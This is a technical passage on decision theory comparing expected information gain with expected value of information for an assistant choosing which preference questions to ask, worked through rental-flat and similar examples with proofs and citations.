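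Or the assistant could ask, "Would you travel an extra half hour for a quiet street?" Suppose nobody who puts the commute first would say yes, and half of those who put quiet first would. The answer gives less information, 0.269 bits. But a "yes" now makes the assistant certain that it should rent B, so the question is worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 points.

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) reports the same effect for a player who has two moves and sees a noisy signal. Some changes to the noise raise the player's expected utility while lowering the mutual information. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, under which a garbled copy of a signal can't be worth more than the original to anyone, whatever they have to decide. Neither question about the street is a garbled copy of the other, so the theorem doesn't rank them.

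### Are near-ties cheap to get wrong?

The desk question may seem like a waste of the user's time. Desk A leads by only 0.02 points, so it might hardly matter which desk the assistant buys.

But the desks are close only in expected utility. One of them is 1 point better for this user, and the assistant can't tell which. If it buys desk A without asking, it picks the worse desk with probability 0.49.

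Suppose B is worth s points more than A or s points less, and A is currently ahead. Then

EVOI(q) = 2s · Σ p(y | q) · d(y)

where d(y) is how far answer y takes the probability past 0.5, and is zero if the answer doesn't take it that far. For the desk, this is 2 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.04 points. The lead of 0.02 points determines how far the belief has to move before it reaches the kink. After that, the value depends on how much further it goes and on the stakes. De Lara and Gossner prove a looser version for any number of options, in which the value of information is at most a constant times the expected distance by which the belief ends up outside the confidence set.

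The objection holds for desks that are nearly the same for every user. If s were 0.01, the laptop question would still have an EIG of 0.0072 bits, but it would be worth 0.0004 points and probably not worth asking.

Information that might change a choice can be worth more than the best option's current lead in expected utility. In *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, Poh and Horvitz (1993) consider someone deciding whether to hold a party indoors or outdoors. With a 0.4 probability of rain, the expected utility is 0.61 indoors and 0.60 outdoors. If the host thought harder about the weather, they would settle on a probability between 0.3 and 0.5, with every value equally likely. The party should be outdoors if that probability is below about 0.39. Poh and Horvitz calculate that the extra thought is worth about 0.022, more than twice the 0.01 lead.

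The kink also makes very small amounts of information worth more than they would be elsewhere. De Lara and Gossner show this with a person who can insure a valuable item against total loss. The insurer charges a fixed fee plus a price for each unit of cover, so insurance isn't worth buying unless the probability of loss is above some threshold. Above the threshold, the person buys more cover as the probability rises. Now the person learns that the true probability is either slightly higher or slightly lower than they thought, by an amount ε:

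- Below the threshold, the news is worth nothing if ε is small enough, because the person still buys no insurance.
- At the threshold, its value is roughly proportional to ε.
- Above the threshold, its value is roughly proportional to ε², because the person only adjusts the amount of cover a little.

So if the shift is a tenth as large, the news is worth a tenth as much at the threshold but only a hundredth as much above it. EIG is roughly proportional to ε² everywhere, except where the belief is already certain, so it isn't higher just because a question is asked near a kink. The insurance example also shows that V isn't always made of straight pieces. It is when the system has a finite list of options, but when the system can choose any amount of something, V can be smoothly curved, and then even a small shift in belief has some value.

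### Higher stakes

As with the name plate, EIG is the same whether the choice is trivial or important. Suppose the user has two job offers and wants the assistant to accept one. The right job is worth 100 points and the wrong one −100, and the assistant has no idea which is which. It can ask a question whose answer points to the right job 60% of the time:

- EIG = 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits
- EVOI = 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−100) − 0 = 20 points

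The assistant also has to pick one of two films for the evening. The right film is worth 1 point and the wrong one −1, again with even odds. The user can truthfully say which film they would prefer, so asking them has an EIG of 1 bit and an EVOI of 1 point. If the assistant has time for only one question and ranks the questions by EIG, it asks about the film.

Multiplying every utility by 100 multiplies every EVOI by 100 and leaves every EIG unchanged. More generally, Whitmeyer (2022) shows in *Making Information More Valuable* that a change to a decision makes all information at least as valuable as before exactly when the new V minus the old V is convex. De Lara shows that this condition is equivalent to keeping the old decision and adding a separate one, with the two payoffs summed. For example, a choice with 100 points at stake has the same value as a choice with 1 point at stake plus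 a side bet of 99 points on the same fact.

Adding another option to the same choice, by contrast, can make information less valuable. If a third film were worth 0.9 points to the user either way, the assistant could show that one without asking. The EVOI of asking about the other two would fall from 1 point to 0.1.

### Rare answers

A question can also be valuable because of an answer that the user probably won't give. Suppose the assistant knows that the user puts the commute first, so flat A is 1 point better than B. But the last tenant of A kept cats, and there is a 2% chance that the user has a cat allergy that would make A 20 points worse than B. Asking about the allergy gives only 0.141 bits, because the assistant is already fairly sure the answer is no. Yet the question is worth 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points. The original question about quiet and commuting gave 0.722 bits and was worth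 half as much.

Large harms also move the kink. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, study a doctor who has to decide whether to treat a possible disease. The doctor should treat if the probability of the disease is above

cost / (cost + benefit)

where the cost is what treatment loses if the patient is healthy, and the benefit is what it gains if the patient is ill. For the assistant, "treatment" means renting B. This costs 1 point if the user has no allergy and gains 20 if they do, so the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048.

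With the threshold this low, even weak evidence can change the choice. Suppose the assistant asks whether the user's eyes ever itch around cats. Everyone with the allergy says yes, and so do 30% of people without it. A "yes" raises the probability of the allergy from 0.02 to 0.064. The assistant should then rent B, even though the user is still about 94% likely to have no allergy. The question gives 0.034 bits and is worth 0.02 × 20 − 0.294 × 1 = 0.106 points, where 0.294 is the probability of a false alarm.

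If the allergy would make A 100 points worse, the threshold falls to 1/101, which is below the 0.02 chance of an allergy. The assistant should then rent B unless it learns more. A truthful answer about the allergy is worth 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 points, all from the more likely answer, "no", which lets the assistant switch back to A. Making the allergy even worse wouldn't add to this value, since B is already a safe choice.

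De Lara and Gossner compare two ways of gathering evidence for a very short time. One is to watch a noisy measurement that drifts up in one state of the world and stays level in the other. The other is to wait for a random event that happens more often in one state. If the decision maker's belief is well away from a kink, a brief look at the measurement has practically no value, because it almost never shifts the belief far enough to reach the kink. The random event probably won't happen during a brief wait, but if it does, it shifts the belief by a large step. When that step crosses a kink, the value of waiting grows in proportion to the waiting time from the start.

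### The most that a bit can be worth

There is a limit to how much value a small amount of information can have. *Search as Computation Allocation* proves it for losses, and the same argument works for utilities. Let R be the range of utility, meaning the gap between the highest and lowest utility that any option could have. Let I be the EIG in nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats). Then

EVOI ≤ R · √(I/2)

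The proof has four steps:

1. Measure how far an answer moves the belief by its total variation distance, TV. This is the amount of probability that has to move from some values of θ to others to turn the prior into the posterior. Moving that much probability can change the expected utility of an option by at most R · TV. Since this is true for every option, it is also true for the best one, so V changes by at most R · TV.
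2. Average over the answers. The EVOI is the average change in V, so it is at most R times the average of TV.
3. Apply Pinsker's inequality, which states that TV ≤ √(D/2). Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, Σ p(θ | y, q) · ln(p(θ | y, q) / p(θ)), another measure of how far the belief has moved.
4. Apply Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average. The average of D over the answers is exactly I, and the bound follows.

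For the question about the jobs, R is 200 and I is 0.0201 nats, so the bound is 200 × √0.01007 = 20.07 points, while the true value is 20. The bound is nearly tight because either answer moves the belief for one of the jobs from 0.5 to 0.6, and the assistant acts on both answers. Total variation is 0.1 in each case and R · TV is exactly 20, so the gap of 0.07 comes entirely from Pinsker's inequality.

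For most of the other questions the bound is much looser:

| Question | EIG (bits) | R (points) | Bound on EVOI | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job, answer right 60% of the time | 0.029 | 200 | 20.07 | 20 |
| Film | 1 | 2 | 1.18 | 1 |
| Quiet or commute? | 0.722 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| Cat allergy, 20 points worse | 0.141 | 21 | 4.65 | 0.4 |
| Desk | 0.0072 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Sofa | 0.078 | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
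| Kitchen, unrelated to quiet | 3 | 9 | 9.18 | 0 |

A question whose answer gives no information can't have any value to the decision, and one whose answer gives very little can't have much value unless the stakes are high. But an informative answer isn't necessarily valuable, as in the sofa and kitchen examples.

Pallone and colleagues give a related result for when the goal is to classify a user's preferences correctly. They use Fano's inequality to show that the lower bound on the error rises linearly with the entropy left in the posterior, so a system that leaves a lot of entropy can't classify well.

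The bound could help a system skip some questions without re-solving its decision for each answer. If asking has a penalty equivalent to 0.15 points and R is 2, no question with an EIG below about 0.016 bits can be worth asking by itself, which rules out the desk question. But with R at 200, as for the jobs, the cut-off is less than two millionths of a bit, which rules out almost nothing. The cut-off falls this far partly because the bound depends on the square root of the EIG. If the answer about the jobs were right only 51% of the time, the EIG would fall to a hundredth of its earlier value, but the EVOI would fall only to a tenth, or 2 points.

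The information in the bound also has to cover everything about θ that affects how good the options are. *Search as Computation Allocation* warns that information about which option is best may not be enough. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of user, and half of each kind prefer flat B to flat A. Among the first kind, B is 10 points better than A for those who prefer it and 1 point worse for the rest. Among the second kind, B is 1 point better for those who prefer it and 10 points worse for the rest. Finding out which kind the user is gives no information about which flat is better for them. But the assistant should rent B to the first kind, for an expected gain of 4.5 points over A, and A to the second. The flats have equal expected value before the assistant asks, so asking which kind the user is has an EVOI of 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25 points.

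## How to build the decision into the measure of uncertainty

EIG doesn't reflect the choice to be made or how harmful a mistake would be. One remedy is to still aim at reducing uncertainty but measure it differently. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, DeGroot (1962) defined the information in an experiment as the expected difference between the uncertainty before it and the uncertainty after it, and allowed measures of uncertainty other than Shannon's. DeGroot argued that the right measure would usually depend on what the knowledge is for. If the experimenter can list the possible actions and their losses, the loss function should determine the measure.

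### Entropy as the lowest achievable loss

Suppose the system must end by taking some action a, and then suffers a loss that depends on a and on the user's true parameters θ. The decision-theoretic entropy of a belief p is

H(p) = inf over a of E_p[loss(a, θ)]

Here E_p is the average over the belief, and "inf" (infimum) means the lowest value that any action can reach or approach. So H(p) is the loss the system should expect if it must act now and acts as well as its belief allows. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) calls H(p) a generalised entropy, because Shannon entropy is one case of it.

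A measure of uncertainty shouldn't rise on average when an answer arrives. H(p) meets this condition for any loss, and the proof is short:

1. Fix an action a. Its expected loss is Σ p(θ) · loss(a, θ), which is linear in p. If p is a mixture of two beliefs, p₁ with weight w and p₂ with weight 1 − w, then the expected loss of a under p is the same mixture of its expected losses under p₁ and p₂.
2. Under p₁, the expected loss of a is at least H(p₁), because H(p₁) is the lowest that any action achieves. Under p₂ it is at least H(p₂). So the expected loss of a under p is at least w · H(p₁) + (1 − w) · H(p₂).
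3. This is true of every action, so it is true of the best one: H(p) ≥ w · H(p₁) + (1 − w) · H(p₂). A function with this property is called concave.
4. The prior is the average of the posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of the answers. Applying step 3 to them shows that H(prior) is at least the expected value of H(posterior).

A system that gets the answer before acting can choose a different action for each possible answer, instead of having to use one action for all of them.

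Step 4 relies on the posteriors averaging to the prior. Bayes' rule guarantees this, but approximate updating may not. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) gives an example from linear regression, using a common approximation called mean-field variational inference. The model's expected future prediction no longer matches its current one, and three forms of an information-gain formula that should agree give different scores for the same experiment. The formulas have exact solutions in this example, so sampling error can't explain the difference.

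### One formula for both scores

Once H is fixed, the score of a question q is the expected fall in H:

score(q) = H(p) − Σ p(y | q) · H(p after y)

This has the same form as the formula for EIG, with H in place of Shannon entropy. The choice of action and loss determines what it measures.

**Reporting a distribution.** Let the action be to report a probability distribution r over θ, with a loss of −log₂ r(θ). This is the log loss, and it is large when the report gives a low probability to the true value. The expected loss splits into two parts:

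−Σ p(θ) · log₂ r(θ) = −Σ p(θ) · log₂ p(θ) + Σ p(θ) · log₂(p(θ) / r(θ))

The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from r, which is never negative and is zero only when r = p. The system therefore minimizes its expected loss by reporting its actual belief. That minimum is the Shannon entropy, and the score is then the EIG.

**Picking an option.** Let the action be to pick an option x, with a loss equal to minus its utility. The lowest expected loss is −max EU(x), and the score is

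−max EU(x) + Σ p(y | q) · max EU(x | y, q)

which is the EVOI.

**Picking an option, with regret as the loss.** Regret is the utility of the truly best option minus the utility of the chosen one. The entropy is then

H(p) = E_p[utility of the truly best option] − max EU(x)

The first term does not depend on the system's choice. Its average over the posteriors equals its value under the prior, so it cancels in the difference, and the score is again the EVOI.

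Regret and minus utility give every question the same score, but regret is the better measure of uncertainty because it is never negative and is zero when the assistant knows θ. With minus utility, an assistant that knows B is the better flat has an "uncertainty" of −1. *Uncertainty functionals revisited* (Bect and Zhu, 2026) follows DeGroot in requiring a measure of uncertainty to be zero at certainty, but doesn't require it to be positive everywhere else. Such a measure can therefore track uncertainty about some features of an unknown and ignore the rest. For example, an assistant that knows how the user feels about quiet but not about the kitchen has a regret entropy of zero and a Shannon entropy of 3 bits.

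The regret entropy has come up twice in the flats example, as the value of clairvoyance and as the expected loss that Chajewska and colleagues use to decide when to stop asking questions.

Grünwald and Dawid derive several other entropies in the same way:

| Final action | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Report a distribution | Log loss | Shannon entropy |
| Pick an option | Regret | Expected regret of the Bayes-optimal choice |
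| Name the true value | 0 if right, 1 if wrong | 1 − the highest probability |
| Report a distribution | Squared error of the probabilities (Brier score) | 1 − Σ p(θ)² |
| Estimate a number | Squared error | Variance |

Some evidence from machine learning suggests that the choice of measure matters in practice. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) builds measures of a classifier's uncertainty from the log, Brier and right-or-wrong losses. It shows that when a classifier can leave its most uncertain cases unanswered, the measure should ideally come from the same loss that scores its answers. A right-or-wrong measure also worked best for choosing which examples to learn from, but mutual information, which comes from the log loss, worked best for detecting inputs unlike the training data. None of these tasks is preference elicitation, though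 the first is similar in that a known loss scores each final answer.

### A flat that might be worth 10 points more

In the original example, a mistake costs 1 point whichever flat is the wrong one. Suppose instead that B is worth 10 points more than A if the user values quiet above a short commute, and still 1 point less otherwise. The probability of "quiet" is 0.2 as before. Now

- EU(A) = 0
- EU(B) = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1.2

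The Bayes-optimal choice is B, even though A is the better flat for this user with probability 0.8. An assistant that rented the flat most likely to be best would rent A, which has lower expected utility.

If the user truthfully says which matters more, the entropy falls to zero under each loss, so the score is whatever the entropy was before the question:

- **Log loss.** The entropy is 0.722 bits, so the question scores 0.722.
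- **Right or wrong on naming the best flat.** The assistant names A and is wrong with probability 0.2, so the question scores 0.2.
- **Regret.** Renting A has an expected regret of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and renting B has an expected regret of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The lower figure is the entropy, so the question scores 0.8.

The usual EVOI formula also gives the last figure: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 − 1.2 = 0.8. The three scores in the original example were 0.722, 0.2 and 0.2, so raising the stakes on one side changed only the score under regret.

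It can also reverse the ranking of two questions. In the original example, "Would you like a quiet street?" was worth nothing and "Would you travel an extra half hour for a quiet street?" was worth 0.1 points.

With 10 points at stake, the assistant initially plans to rent B, so a question helps only if an answer could make it switch to A. B is the better choice whenever the probability of "quiet" is above 1/11, or about 0.091. A "no" to the first question rules out "quiet", so the assistant avoids a bad flat in 60% of cases and gains 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points. A "no" to the second question only lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.111, which is still above 0.091, so the assistant rents B whatever the user says.

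| Loss | Quiet street? | Extra half hour? |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss (EIG, in bits) | 0.322 | 0.269 |
| Right or wrong on naming the best flat | 0 | 0.1 |
| Regret, original flats (points) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Regret, B worth up to 10 more (points) | 0.6 | 0 |

The right-or-wrong loss agrees with regret in the original example only because both mistakes cause the same regret there. EIG ranks the questions wrongly in the original example and correctly in the second version. The correct ranking is luck, because each question's EIG score is the same in both versions.

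*Changes in Utility as Information* considers measuring the information in a particular answer by the change in achievable utility, and points out that this change can be negative. In this version of the flats, the assistant's achievable utility falls from 1.2 to 0 if the user says "commute" and rises from 1.2 to 10 if the user says "quiet". The average change is correct, at 0.8 × (−1.2) + 0.2 × 8.8 = 0.8 points, but the measure attributes the gain to "quiet", even though that answer only confirms the plan to rent B and "commute" is the one that changes it.

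The same 0.8 points is also the average amount the assistant would lose by sticking to its old plan after hearing the answer. It would lose nothing after "quiet", but after "commute", which has probability 0.8, it would lose 1 point by still renting B. Grünwald and Dawid call this kind of loss a discrepancy between two beliefs. It is the extra loss someone expects from taking the action that suits one belief when the other is correct, and it can't be negative for any answer. For the log loss, the discrepancy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and its average over the answers is the EIG.

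### The decision that Shannon entropy stands for

An assistant's job is rarely to report a probability distribution over a user's preferences and be scored by log loss. But when the unknown is a yes/no fact, log loss is equivalent to a large collection of ordinary decisions, which makes it clearer what EIG rewards.

Let p be the probability that the answer is yes. Consider a choice between acting and not acting, in which acting when the truth is "no" loses c, and failing to act when the truth is "yes" loses 1 − c. The expected losses are c(1 − p) and (1 − c)p. They are equal when p = c, so the system should act if p is above c. The entropy of this threshold decision is

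h_c(p) = min( c(1 − p), (1 − c)p )

The graph of this against p is tent-shaped, with a peak of c(1 − c) at p = c. Both versions of the flats example are threshold decisions in which "acting" means renting B. The original has a cutoff of 1/2 and twice these losses, while the version with 10 points at stake has a cutoff of 1/11 and eleven times these losses.

Now add up the entropies of the threshold decisions for every cutoff c between 0 and 1, giving each the weight 1/(c(1 − c)):

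∫₀¹ h_c(p) / (c(1 − c)) dc

The integral has two parts:

1. For cutoffs below p, acting is best and the entropy is c(1 − p). Dividing by c(1 − c) leaves (1 − p)/(1 − c). Its integral from 0 to p is −(1 − p) · ln(1 − p).
2. For cutoffs above p, not acting is best and the entropy is (1 − c)p. Dividing by c(1 − c) leaves p/c. Its integral from p to 1 is −p · ln p.

The sum is −p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p), the Shannon entropy in nats. For the flats, with p = 0.2, the two terms are 0.3219 and 0.1785, which add up to 0.5004 nats, or 0.722 bits.

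The weight divides each tent by its peak height, c(1 − c), so every tent is exactly 1 high. Shannon entropy therefore treats all cutoffs alike once each decision is scaled so that its entropy is 1 at its most uncertain point. This scaling inflates the losses in lopsided decisions. With a cutoff of 0.01, failing to act when the truth is "yes" loses 100, and acting when it is "no" loses about 1.01.

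Expected reductions in entropy add up in the same way as the entropies, so the EIG of a question about a yes/no fact, in nats, is the sum of its EVOIs for all these threshold decisions, with the same weights. Each decision has a kink at its own cutoff, and spreading the kinks over the whole range produces the smooth arch.

The question about napping on the sofa, which moved the probability from 0.90 to either 0.99 or 0.81, was worth nothing at the assistant's cutoff of 0.5. But it has value for every decision with a cutoff between 0.81 and 0.99, and its EIG of 0.078 bits comes entirely from those decisions. If sofa B were 9 points worse than A instead of 1 when it is the wrong choice, the cutoff would be 0.9. The two sofas would then have equal expected utility before the question, and the answer would be worth 0.5 × (0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 9) = 0.45 points. An assistant that ranks questions by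 EIG credits the nap question for its value to this hypothetical choice and many others that the assistant doesn't have to make.

Other entropies correspond to other weights on the cutoffs:

- If every cutoff has the same weight of 4, the integral is 2p(1 − p), which is the Brier entropy.
- If all the weight is on a cutoff of 1/2, the result is proportional to min(p, 1 − p), the entropy for the right-or-wrong loss.

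So the Brier entropy gives relatively less weight than Shannon's to decisions in which one mistake is far worse than the other. The choice between these two smooth measures can also affect which information looks better. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) construct two sequences of forecasts that are both perfectly calibrated, so that, for example, events given a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time. The first sequence does at least as well as the second under the Brier score but worse under the spherical score, another standard one.

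When θ has more than two possible values, Shannon entropy still breaks down into yes/no questions. For instance, three even-odds questions are enough to pick out one of the kitchen's eight equally likely values: whether the kitchen is worth 4 points or more, then which half of the remaining range its value is in, then which of the last two values is correct. Each question contributes 1 bit. Those 3 bits would be useful to someone whose decisions depended on the kitchen's exact value, such as whether to give up 5 points for it.

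### A gambler who should maximise information

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, found a single decision in which an answer is worth exactly its EIG. A gambler receives the results of baseball games over a private wire before the bookmakers do. The teams are evenly matched and a winning bet pays even money. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler should bet everything on each game, doubling the money every time.

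If the wire is wrong 10% of the time, betting everything still gives the highest expected capital. But the gambler then loses everything at the first wrong message, which will come sooner or later. Kelly therefore looked at the growth rate, the average increase per bet in log₂ of the gambler's capital over a long series. The growth rate is highest when the gambler bets 80% of the capital each time, and it is then 1 − 0.469 = 0.531. This is also the number of bits each message carries about the result.

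The connection with log loss appears when a bookmaker takes bets on several possible values of θ at fair odds, so that a successful bet on a value with probability p(θ) returns 1/p(θ) times the stake. Suppose the gambler puts a share r(θ) of the capital on each value:

1. When the true value is θ, the capital is multiplied by r(θ)/p(θ).
2. The growth is the log of this, log₂ r(θ) − log₂ p(θ). The first part is minus the log loss of "reporting" r.
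3. The gambler does best to set r equal to the posterior, just as a forecaster under log loss does best to report it.
4. Averaged over θ and the answers, the growth rate is H(θ) − Σ p(y | q) · H(θ | y, q), which is the EIG.

Suppose a bookmaker took bets on what the assistant's users care about. At fair odds, "quiet" would return 5 times the stake and "commute" 1.25 times. A gambler who knew each new user's truthful answer would have a growth rate of 0.2 × log₂ 5 + 0.8 × log₂ 1.25 = 0.722. If the answers were right only 90% of the time, the growth rate would be 0.358. Each growth rate equals the EIG of the corresponding version of the question.

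Kelly showed that, as long as the bookmaker takes no cut, the answer raises the growth rate by the same amount at any odds, fair or not. When the bookmaker does take a cut, the result is more complicated and less directly linked to information.

The result depends on reinvestment. Kelly also imagines a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler should maximise expected winnings, so information has a different value for him. If the answers about the assistant's users are always right, his expected profit is 1 dollar a week, and if they are right 90% of the time, it is 0.80 dollars. The noise halves the first gambler's growth rate but reduces the second gambler's expected profit by only a fifth.

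Renting a flat is more like the weekly dollar, because the assistant makes one choice and the user's satisfaction with it doesn't multiply the value of later choices. Kelly made a similar complaint about radar engineers who designed detectors to maximise the transmission rate. Nobody had shown that the rate measured anything useful for radar, and he wrote that "without further analysis such a procedure is unjustified."

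### Choosing an entropy means choosing a decision

Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for finding the highest point of a function that is expensive to evaluate, such as how well a material performs as its recipe varies. Each evaluation is like a question, and researchers had developed separate rules for choosing the next one, some based on information and others on value. Neiswanger, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Bayesian Optimization with Decision-theoretic Entropies*, prove that three well-known types of rule all maximise the expected fall in a decision-theoretic entropy:

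- In entropy search, the final action is to report a distribution over some property of the function, such as the location of its highest point. The loss is the log loss.
- In knowledge gradient, the final action is to pick any point. The loss is minus the function's value there.
- In expected improvement, the loss is the same, but the system must pick a point it has already evaluated.

For an assistant, the "points" would be options and the function would be the user's utility. Knowledge gradient then corresponds to EVOI. Expected improvement would suit an assistant that can recommend only flats the user has already rated. Entropy search, when it targets the location of the highest point, corresponds to information about the best option, which a later section covers as a working rule.

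The same framework provides scores for decisions that had none. Neiswanger and colleagues give the example of a system that makes k final guesses and is judged only on the best one, which is also how a shortlist works. If the assistant can take the user to see both flats and let the user choose, the only action is the shortlist {A, B}, and its regret is zero for every θ. The entropy and the score of every question are then zero, although the assistant is as unsure as before about quiet and commuting. With a hundred flats and room for five on the list, a question could have value again, but only if its answer could change which five were chosen.

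Every loss, then, produces an entropy. The converse is also true when θ has a finite number of values: any concave measure of uncertainty is the entropy of some decision problem. Grünwald and Dawid prove this by constructing the problem, apart from some technicalities where the belief rules a value out entirely:

1. Start with any concave function H. At each belief r, draw a flat surface that touches the graph of H at r. Because H is concave, the surface is never below the graph.
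2. Let the action be to report a belief r, and let the loss when θ is the true value be the height of r's surface at the point where θ is certain.
3. The surface is flat, so the expected loss under a belief p is its height at p. That is at least H(p), and it equals H(p) when r = p.

So the system minimizes its expected loss by reporting its true belief, and that minimum is H(p). If H is Shannon entropy, this construction gives the log loss.

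A designer who picks an uncertainty measure with this property has therefore picked a decision problem, perhaps without realising it. Some natural measures don't have the property. Suppose a designer counts the values of θ needed to cover at least 90% of the belief. If one of two values has a probability of 0.92, the count is 1. If an answer is equally likely to move that probability to 1.00 or 0.84, the count becomes 1 or 2, so the average rises to 1.5. No loss function can produce this measure, because under any loss function an answer can't raise the average uncertainty.

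Bect and Zhu prove that when θ has infinitely many possible values, as with continuous weights, concavity is still necessary for a measure never to rise on average, but no longer sufficient. They also give conditions under which the property does hold. Anyone who invents an uncertainty measure for continuous weights should check these conditions. They matter less for a measure derived from a loss, because the system can always ignore the answer, as with EVOI, provided the expected losses are well defined.

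*ACTION-BED* (Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth, 2026) extends the equivalence from single questions to whole plans, in which each question can depend on earlier answers. Its theorem uses proper scoring rules, which are penalties for reported distributions that are lowest on average when the reporter gives their true belief. Grünwald and Dawid had shown that any loss can be turned into such a rule if the penalty for a reported belief is the loss from the action that would be best under it. In the second version of the flats, reports of 0.2 and 0.9 for "quiet" both lead to flat B, so they receive the same penalty. Lying can't lower the expected penalty here, but it may leave it unchanged. The paper proves that a plan has the lowest expected final loss exactly when it has the lowest expected remaining entropy under the matching scoring rule. Maximising EIG is therefore right for a system whose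 final task is to report a distribution under log loss, and minimising expected variance is right for one that must estimate a number under squared error.

The two descriptions rank plans identically but lead to different computations. To find the remaining entropy, a system has to work out the posterior after every possible series of answers. Rossa and colleagues instead search directly for a rule that maps answers to final actions, which needs only simulated users and simulated answers. The flats show how this works. Suppose B could be worth 10 points more and the user's answer is right 90% of the time. There are four rules the assistant could follow:

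- always rent A: 0 points
- always rent B: 1.2 points
- rent B after "quiet" and A after "commute": 0.18 × 10 − 0.08 × 1 = 1.72 points
- rent A after "quiet" and B after "commute": 0.02 × 10 − 0.72 × 1 = −0.52 points

The best rule gives 1.72 points and the best rule that ignores the answer gives 1.2, so the EVOI is 0.52 points, calculated without using a posterior. For problems with many options and a long series of questions, Rossa and colleagues train one neural network to choose the questions and another to choose the final action, and they test this approach in experiments.

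### When someone else makes the choice

All these results assume that whoever acts on the answers makes the Bayes-optimal choice, which may not be true when someone other than the questioner decides. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) studies experimenters who gather data for a regulator, a customer or the public and can't control how the recipients use it. More information can then make the outcome worse.

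Suppose the assistant asks the questions, but the user's brother signs the lease. B could again be worth 10 points more than A, so the right cutoff for renting B is a 1/11 probability of "quiet". The brother is more cautious and rents B only if that probability is at least 0.15. At the current probability of 0.2, he rents B, which is the right choice and has an expected utility of 1.2.

The assistant could ask a question whose answer would move the probability to 0.26 or 0.14, equally likely:

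- at 0.26, the brother rents B, with an expected utility of 2.6 − 0.74 = 1.86
- at 0.14, he rents A, with a utility of 0, although B would have given 1.4 − 0.86 = 0.54
- expected utility with the answer: 0.5 × 1.86 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.93

Asking lowers the expected utility by 0.27 points. If the assistant were signing the lease, it would rent B after either answer, so the question would have zero value.

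No entropy can represent this problem. For the brother, the question should rank below asking nothing, which scores zero. But by the proof at the start of this section, every decision-theoretic entropy gives the question a score of zero or more. EIG gives it a positive score, because the answer changes the belief.

Suppose a rule bases its choice on the posterior, and θ has a finite number of values. Iqbal and Rainforth show that a more informative experiment can then give a worse expected result than a garbled copy of it exactly when the expected loss of the rule's choice isn't a concave function of the belief. The brother's expected regret is 10p when p is below 0.15 and 1 − p above, so it jumps from 1.5 down to 0.85 at his cutoff. A concave function can't jump like that. The Bayes-optimal rule switches where the two lines cross, so its expected regret has a kink there but no jump.

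Not every question does harm. If the user truthfully told the brother which mattered more, the brother would always rent the right flat, and the answer would be worth 0.8 points. Answers are risky when they move the probability to between 1/11 and 0.15, where his choice differs from the best one. Iqbal and Rainforth split the total expected loss into the loss a Bayes-optimal decision maker would expect with the same data and the extra loss from the rule's mistakes. For the question above, the extra loss is 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.27 points.

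In one of their simulations, a manufacturer inspects a batch of goods before a sceptical customer decides whether to accept it. The customer suspects four of the batch's 16 zones and accepts only if at least 80% sure that the batch is good. A plan designed for a Bayes-optimal decision with the manufacturer's own beliefs and losses usually stopped inspecting early. The customer then accepted fewer than 1% of batches, and the average loss was 0.648. The average loss was 0.524 when zones were inspected at random for the full 30 inspections, and 0.432 under a plan that aimed to maximise EIG. It fell to 0.265 under a plan designed around the customer's actual rule, which made 96% of its first five inspections in the zones the customer suspected.

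The assistant can handle the brother in the same way, by replacing the best choice after each answer with the choice he would make. The calculation is no harder than for EVOI, but the assistant needs to know his rule, or have some idea of which rules he might follow and average over them. Iqbal and Rainforth show that the expected loss averaged over rules can be concave even when it isn't concave for any single rule, provided the answers give no information about which rule applies. When it is concave, extra information again does no harm on average, and some entropy represents the problem.

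## How to aim information gain at the decision

Computing EVOI exactly requires finding the best option after every possible answer to every question. For a robot planning its movements, finding a single best option can take hours. Several rules avoid most of this work. They still score a question by how much uncertainty it removes, but only uncertainty about something more directly relevant to the decision than the whole of θ.

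### Uncertainty about which option is best

The most direct target is the best option itself, a*. A question's score is then the expected fall in the entropy of a*, which is the part of the EIG that concerns the decision:

score(q) = H(a*) − Σ p(y | q) · H(a* | y, q)

If the belief is a sample of values of θ, the system can compute this in four steps:

1. Find the best option for each sampled θ.
2. For each possible answer to a question, reweight the samples by how probable they make that answer.
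3. Add up the weights of the samples that share a best option, and take the entropy of the totals.
4. Average over the answers, and subtract the result from the entropy before the question.

Only the first step involves the decision problem, and the system does it once, however many questions it considers.

Cohn uses this rule as a baseline and proves that it limits the system's expected loss. If H is the entropy of a* in nats and R is the range of utility, the expected regret of the Bayes-optimal choice is at most (1 − e^(−H)) · R. Entropy is the average of −ln p over the options, so it can't be lower than −ln p for the most probable one. That option therefore has a probability of at least e^(−H) of being the best. A system that chose it would lose nothing if it was the best and at most R otherwise, and the Bayes-optimal choice does at least as well. For flats A and B, H is 0.50 nats and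 R is 2, so the bound is 0.79 points, while the actual expected regret is 0.2.

The rule ignores the size of mistakes, as the name plate showed, so it wastes questions on options of nearly equal worth. For example, flat A might be available on the second or the third floor, with the user equally likely to prefer either and the preferred floor worth 0.01 points more. The best option is then B with probability 0.2 and each version of A with probability 0.4. Asking about the floor gives 0.8 bits about the best option, and asking about quiet gives 0.722. The floor question therefore ranks first, although its EVOI is 0.005 points, compared with about 0.2 for the quiet question.

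### Surveys for the quantities that managers use

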